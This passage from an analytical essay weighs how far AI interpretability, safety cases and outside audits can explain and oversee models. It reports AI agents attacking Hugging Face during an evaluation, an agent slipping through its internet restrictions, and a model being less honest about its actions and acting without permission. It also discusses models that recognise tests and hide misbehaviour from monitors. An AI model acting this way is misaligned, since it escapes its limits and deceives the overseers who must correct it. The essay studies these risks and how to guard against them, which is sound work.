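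The credit researchers could look for a company that moved its staff from irregular to regular pay, and compare defaults before and after. If defaults fell and nothing else had changed, the researchers would have evidence for their conclusion even though the network was still opaque. But unless they first knew that irregular income affected the network's predictions, they would have no reason to attribute the conclusion to the network. Opacity therefore matters somewhat more than Sullivan's argument suggests, though running the network a few times with changed incomes might be enough to show whether irregular income had this effect.

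Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are more worried about the scientists. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI:

- An **Oracle** searches and summarises the literature.
- A **Surrogate** produces data in place of, for instance, human participants.
- A **Quant** analyses datasets too large for people.
- An **Arbiter** judges papers.

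Scientists hope that AI in these roles will make them more productive and less biased. Messeri and Crockett warn that it can also make scientists believe they understand more than they do. If most laboratories adopt the same tools, they may neglect questions and methods that the tools handle badly, and become less likely to notice shared errors. For example, if ten teams replace survey participants with the same language model, agreement between their results is much weaker evidence than agreement between ten surveys of people.

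Explanations may not solve this problem. A fluent explanation of a model's prediction could strengthen a scientist's illusion of understanding, as GPT-3's deceptive explanations strengthened people's false beliefs about headlines. The team could test its understanding the way the bank could test its officers, by predicting the network's output for new borrowers before running it.

### Whether the chance to understand AI is narrowing

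Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Science* in June 2026 that people have less and less time left to understand AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* summarises their argument. AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can move faster than people can follow. Performance may keep improving while people understand less about what produced it, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. They also warn of interactional opacity, in which AI agents communicate with one another in ways that drift away from human language and reasoning.

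Horvitz and West also expect agents that work with people for long periods to learn their preferences, fears and need to belong. People would then understand AI systems less even as the systems understood them better. Models that recognise a test may give the answers evaluators expect, so Horvitz and West want tests closer to real use. They fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

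Horvitz and West mainly demand that AI systems which contribute to their own development produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. They don't ask anyone to understand every parameter, and they think partial understanding is valuable if it reveals a risk while people can still correct it.

The window is narrowing only if AI systems are changing faster than the tools for studying them are improving. Recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's, while Anthropic's J-lens made some internal activity easier to read. Even if the tools are keeping up, Horvitz and West have a good reason for urgency, because a fault that one model passes to its successors may become harder to trace with each generation.

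The explanations they demand may be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added in a different way, and a model could just as easily give a textbook reason for a change to its successor's training. The supporting information is therefore more important than the explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system removes duplicate documents from the training data and also removes most texts about how developers test models. The next model's score rises from 70 to 74, and the system attributes the gain to removing the duplicates. The researchers then train a model with only the duplicates removed, and it scores 71. That change accounts for only one of the four points, so the researchers should find out what the other change did.

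They can run this test only if they have a complete record of the changes and enough computing power. Testing every combination of two changes takes four training runs, but ten changes would take 1,024. A developer that wants to understand how its AI systems are affecting later models may therefore have to limit how many changes those systems make at once.

### Whether a safety case requires an explanation

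Some research can cause harm before anyone publishes or sells the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Other dangerous industries manage such risks partly through safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, saying that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

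This kind of explanation justifies the developer's decision, and may not include any account of why the system produces particular outputs. AGI Safety Security's *Safety Cases* describes several arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is not capable of serious harm, and support this with tests of its abilities. It could also argue that people would notice a harmful action and correct it before it caused harm (a control argument), or that training has led the system to pursue the intended goal (an incentives argument). Only an understanding argument depends directly on analysing the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. AGI Safety Security says that progress in interpretability "could eventually enable" this.

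On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal has three parts (alignment training, containment and monitoring), according to The Indian Express. Developers would:

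- clean up training data, and avoid rewarding models for cheating;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run;
- use versions of the model from the current run to look for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works;
- keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter;
- monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run.

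These measures mostly support arguments about control and incentives. None requires the developer to explain the model's internal calculations, though monitoring its chain of thought comes close. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's release or its use inside the company. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. That month it also engaged Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse model internals. Thezvi quotes OpenAI as calling this assessment complementary to its safety cases. Internal analysis can therefore add evidence, but this is a weaker role than being required before a run can continue.

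A developer can contain a model without understanding it as long as the barriers hold, but sometimes they fail. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that about a week before OpenAI's proposal, one of the company's agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Tests can also give a developer enough reason to stop, even without an explanation of the model's behaviour. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Good results are a weaker reason to continue, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. thezvi thinks OpenAI's proposal would be far ahead of current practice if developers fully implemented it, but does not know whether it would be enough.

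OpenAI later called for shared rules across several laboratories. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive level of capability, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor how to pass the check.

### What outsiders can test with each kind of access

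Other people can judge a safety case only if they can check its evidence. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems. But he says that nobody outside those laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. A laboratory can give outsiders access to different things, none of which is an explanation by itself.

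| What the laboratory opens | What outsiders can test | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model on the company's servers | How it responds to inputs they choose | Whether the company has changed it since |
| Weights | The same on a fixed version, and the effect of altering its internal activity | Which training examples led to a behaviour |
| Training data | Whether test questions appeared in it, or biased loan decisions | What the model learned from it |
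| Training code | With the data and enough computing power, whether the same training produces a similar model | Why the model gives a particular output |
| Test questions, prompts and full results | Whether the reported score is right | How the model behaves outside the test |

Open weights have been particularly useful for research on explanations. Young's hint experiment and Nanda's check of the J-lens both used them, and Dhoot and colleagues also relied on the intermediate versions of OLMo-3 that its developer published. But a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and someone may remove the safeguards. Giving access to a few vetted examiners is more sensible for a dangerous model.

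Companies publish less about their models than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scores large AI developers on how much they disclose. It covers 13 companies and uses 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score fell to 40, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) gives the previous average as 58.

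The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added four companies and made several indicators stricter. The new companies alone cannot explain the fall, because all four would have had to score zero for the other nine to average 58. Stricter indicators may account for some of the rest. The index measures disclosure, so IBM's first place does not show that anyone can explain its models' outputs better than its competitors'.

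OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors offer more limited access. Besides Goodfire, it chose Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The assessors can receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

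### What a research team owes depends on its claim

A rule against developing systems that nobody can explain would block much of the research that produces explanations. Lindsey and colleagues could find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers only because Anthropic had already trained it. Developers could study smaller models first, but what they learned might not apply to a larger one.

A team that announces a theorem should provide a machine-checked proof, or at least one that a specialist can follow, but need not explain the model that found it. A team that claims to have discovered a cause should explain which inputs its model relied on and provide evidence from outside the model that those inputs matter. If a team claims that its model solved a problem from a single prompt, or never left its sandbox, others need access to the records or the model, because the team's own explanation would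 be another claim to check.

The team's duties are most demanding when it wants to continue a dangerous training run. If it argues that the model cannot escape or cannot cause serious harm, outsiders can test the barriers and the model's abilities without knowing how the model works. But if the team argues that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence once the model can recognise the tests. The team then also needs an explanation of the model's internals, which current methods cannot fully provide. It should improve the containment until the run is safe even if the model behaves badly, and pause the run if it cannot.

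## What more industry investment would have to achieve

The available explanations often fall short, so many people conclude that companies should spend more on explainability. Whether they are right depends on what companies already do and what the extra money would buy.

### What companies publish and what investors fund

The widest count of corporate research covers all of responsible AI, the study of AI's ethical and social effects, which includes much more than explanations. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) covers peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 by companies that held at least one AI patent. Of the 519 companies that had published AI research, 34.5% had also published on responsible AI. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at leading AI conferences, but stayed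 at roughly 20% to 23% at three conferences on responsible AI.

To find out whether this research reaches products, Ahmed and colleagues counted the papers that US patents cite. Patents cited 88 of the companies' responsible AI papers and 7,532 of their conventional AI papers. The gap is partly because companies wrote far fewer responsible AI papers. Patents are also a poor record of such work, since a company can release a free fairness toolkit or set up an ethics committee without patenting anything. The study also leaves out unpublished research and everything after 2022, including the J-lens.

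Companies seem to neglect explainability less than the rest of responsible AI. In 391 abstracts written only by company researchers, terms related to explainable AI appeared more often than in academic abstracts, while terms related to human rights and the environment appeared less often. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this is because explainable products can help companies satisfy regulators and win customers. Their figures are good evidence that most companies publish little on responsible AI, but weak evidence that companies neglect explanations in particular.

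*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. With credit for joint work divided, the companies produced the equivalent of nine papers on finance in five years. The study searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so it would have missed a paper on credit scoring if neither contained the word "finance" or "financial". But the result fits what has happened in interpretability research, where Anthropic traced how a model adds 36 and 59, and two people at Barclays ran the experiment closest to lending.

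Investors have also put money into start-ups. In February 2026 Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) gives the same figures, but took them from the company's announcement. Goodfire had announced an earlier round of $50 million. OpenAI later engaged the company to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

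These sums reflect what investors hope to earn, and Goodfire plans to earn it mainly by changing how models behave and extracting scientific knowledge from them, rather than by explaining decisions to the people they affect. The company reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Even if both claims are true, neither result gives a rejected loan applicant the reasons for the decision.

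### Two appeals for more money

The best-known appeal for more industry investment is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI models. Amodei wanted developers to have something like an MRI scan that would find a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He said he would bet strongly on developers having one within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set itself the earlier goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

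Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability. He says Anthropic will try to use it to win customers in industries where explanations are especially valuable, and that competitors who dislike this should invest too. He mentions mortgage lending as a field where the law keeps opaque models out. He also asks governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing, and to restrict chip exports to China so that developers in democracies can take more time.

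Amodei runs a company that would gain from some of these measures. The 2027 goal is more useful than the appeal because other people can, in principle, check whether Anthropic reaches it, but its wording makes that difficult. "Most" could mean 51% of problems or 95%, a "problem" could be anything from a bias against one district to a plan to escape, and a tool that flagged every model would detect every problem.

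The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* is a policy memo addressed to the US government. It makes three proposals:

- The government should fund basic research on interpretability through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results.
- Federal agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations, which would look for security weaknesses together.
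- Agencies that buy AI for high-stakes uses should prefer systems that people can interpret.

The case for public money is that companies may not pay for risky research that brings no immediate return. But the funding methods in the memo reward different things. A tax credit rewards a company for spending money, whether or not the research produces any knowledge. A prize or a promise to buy pays only for a method that meets a stated standard, which someone must first write. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that ranking companies' efforts is currently difficult and that standard measures of interpretability may be premature. Without such measures, an agency that preferred interpretable systems would have to rely on suppliers' claims about which systems were interpretable.

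The memo names DARPA, which paid for the earlier programme on explainable AI, as a possible funder. Few papers in the field test explanations on people, so a funder who wants evidence that explanations are useful has to ask for it.

### How far Anthropic has got

In February 2026 Anthropic set a nearer target, recorded in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of safety goals. It aimed to use interpretability by October 1 in its assessments of new models, in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test those assessments thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability part and high confidence in the rest.

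Anthropic (2026) reported the outcome on October 19 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included interpretability evidence. But the company had tested its assessments less extensively than it had intended. It has retired the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

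Routine use is progress, but evidence can appear in every system card without adding anything to what ordinary tests had already found. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best sign that it sometimes adds something, but one important discovery falls far short of detecting most problems.

Another goal on the same roadmap was much easier to check. Anthropic wanted an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It stated beforehand that the system would have to match or exceed what all the participants in its bug bounty, who are paid for finding jailbreaks, could find collectively. It then compared the two on eight questions across three versions of the safeguards, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days, while the participants had taken weeks or months. Anthropic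 judged the comparison itself, but readers can see what result would have counted as failure.

Interpretability needs a similar contest. Amodei describes an exercise that came close. One team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams looked for it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. To find out how much the tools contributed, Anthropic would have to give the same model to teams that could not look inside it. If eight out of ten teams found the fault with the tools and seven out of ten found it without them, the tools would have added little.

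### Reasons that somebody already knows

Companies can report impressive progress that would not help a bank. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Finding 30% would be a scientific achievement, but the bank would still not know whether the reason in a refusal letter was true.

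The bank should ask how often a method finds the right reason when that reason is already known. It could hide an ordinary scorecard behind the interface of its opaque model and have a supplier's software explain 200 refusals. Once the bank has decided whom to compare each applicant with, it can calculate from the scorecard which fact lowered her score the most, and count how often the software names that fact.

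This is an easy test, because a scorecard is far simpler than a neural network. For a harder one, the bank could train a network of the type it uses on records altered so that applicants from one district appear to default more often. It would then change the district in some applications to confirm that the network had learned to give applicants from that district lower scores. Where the district decided the outcome, a faithful explanation would mention it. If the software explains the scorecard correctly but fails to mention the district, it works only on models that the bank could have understood without it.

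A company that wants recognition for its investment should also show that its explanations improve people's decisions. For a lending tool, that means showing results from practicing loan officers.

### What a clean result is worth

A developer that scans a model for faults needs to know how often the scan misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models have a serious fault, and that a tool catches 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

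| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious fault | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

chance of a fault after a clean result = 10 ÷ 865 ≈ 1.2%

chance that an alarm is right = 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%

A clean result lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 5% to 1.2%. That may be low enough for a model that sorts a bank's post, but not for one that could attack other companies' computers. An alarm justifies a closer look, but a developer that cancelled a release after every alarm would be wrong seven times out of ten.

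Better tools would change these figures in different ways, and so would a different share of faulty models.

| What changes | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 30% |
| The tool catches 95% of faulty models | 0.3% | 33% |
| The tool wrongly flags only 1% of sound models | 1.1% | 81% |
| Half of all models have a serious fault | 18% | 89% |

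Catching more faults mainly makes clean results safer to trust, while reducing false alarms mainly saves investigators' time. A developer should therefore decide which it needs before paying for improvements. Buyers should not judge a tool by its catch rate alone. As the last row shows, if serious faults are common, a clean result from the same tool still leaves almost a one in five chance of a fault. Nobody knows how common serious faults are in advanced models.

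The tool's catch rate and false-alarm rate are also hard to measure. If it catches eight out of ten planted faults, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to between 71% and 87%, but that test requires training 100 faulty models. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. False alarms are even harder to count, because nobody can certify that a large model is free of faults, so an apparent false alarm might be a real fault.

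Even the people who sell these tools are cautious about results that show no problems. ZURB, a design company, paraphrases Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, as warning that something may be there even if the J-lens does not show it, and that auditors want more of a guarantee. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it reviewed a sample of its training data for conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It found nothing that its existing checks were not already catching, so it stopped doing the review routinely, and a recent repeat flagged nothing at all. Planting some bad examples in the data would help to show whether the data was clean or the review missed something.

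Even a tool with a high catch rate adds little if it mostly finds faults that ordinary tests already catch. A supplier should therefore report how many faults its tool found that other tests had missed.

### Results in time, and results that others can repeat

An accurate scan doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model if the results arrive after the decision. Anthropic warned in its February goal that interpretability work on its newest models might take longer than the time available before release. It also said it would usually allow temporary internal use of a new model before finishing the audit. Internal use has its own risks, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

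More investment should shorten the time between finishing a model and understanding its results. For example, if a bank's supplier updates a model every month but needs six weeks to analyse each version, the bank will always be explaining its latest loan refusals with an analysis of an older version.

People outside the company must also be able to repeat the results. Strauss and colleagues point out that AI companies hold the records of how people use their systems and how the systems fail, and that those records could expose a company to lawsuits by revealing bias or leaks of private information. A company therefore has a reason not to share them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand the rest. They compare this to the reports of suspicious transactions that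 US banks must file, where the law protects a bank that reports in good faith.

Access to these records would let researchers check whether explanations that worked in a laboratory also work on ordinary requests. The outsiders should choose any planted faults and keep them secret until the company has reported what it found. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

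### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

More money could produce explanations that are more persuasive but no more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues cite scholars who regard some corporate work on responsible AI as "ethics washing", done mostly for show, and patent research suggesting that companies' papers may serve their reputations more than their products. Amodei appeals to competition, but competition would make this problem worse if customers could not tell a true explanation from a convincing one, because the supplier with the cheapest convincing explanations would win. Tests with known answers would remove much of that advantage if the supplier did not see the test cases in advance. The risk is therefore a better reason to pay for results instead of effort than it is to spend nothing.

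Using interpretability to train models, as Goodfire does, carries a less obvious risk. The company detects unwanted behaviour inside a model and changes the parts responsible. This may work well, and reducing hallucinations would be useful. But a model rewarded for internal activity that looks right might learn to change that activity and keep the behaviour, just as a model can learn to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its chain of thought. Developers should therefore check the result with a method they did not use in training.

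Other critics would rather spend the money on testing and safeguards. Strauss and colleagues complain that Anthropic promoted its interpretability work without a matching investment in research on safeguards for models already in use, even as its own reports described criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. Supporters of interpretability partly agree. The Federation of American Scientists says a safety strategy must also include robust evaluations and control measures. Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require scans of models' internals, because nobody yet knows what such a law should specify. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) wants governments to impose duties that include testing for catastrophic risks, bringing in external evaluators and disclosing the results.

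Whether the bank should invest in an explanation tool depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose the tool costs €300,000 a year and helps loan officers correct 60 more wrong refusals than they would with the model's advice alone, at a cost of €5,000 per additional correction. If the same sum would pay for staff who check foreign credit records and correct 100 wrong refusals, the bank should hire the staff first. It may do better still by paying someone to build a readable model, which would give every applicant faithful reasons without a separate tool.

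A developer of advanced models has a stronger reason to keep paying for research on model internals, because behavioural tests become less informative once a model can recognise them, and more tests of the same kind would not solve that problem. But the developer should not count the resulting tools among its safeguards until it knows how many faults they miss.
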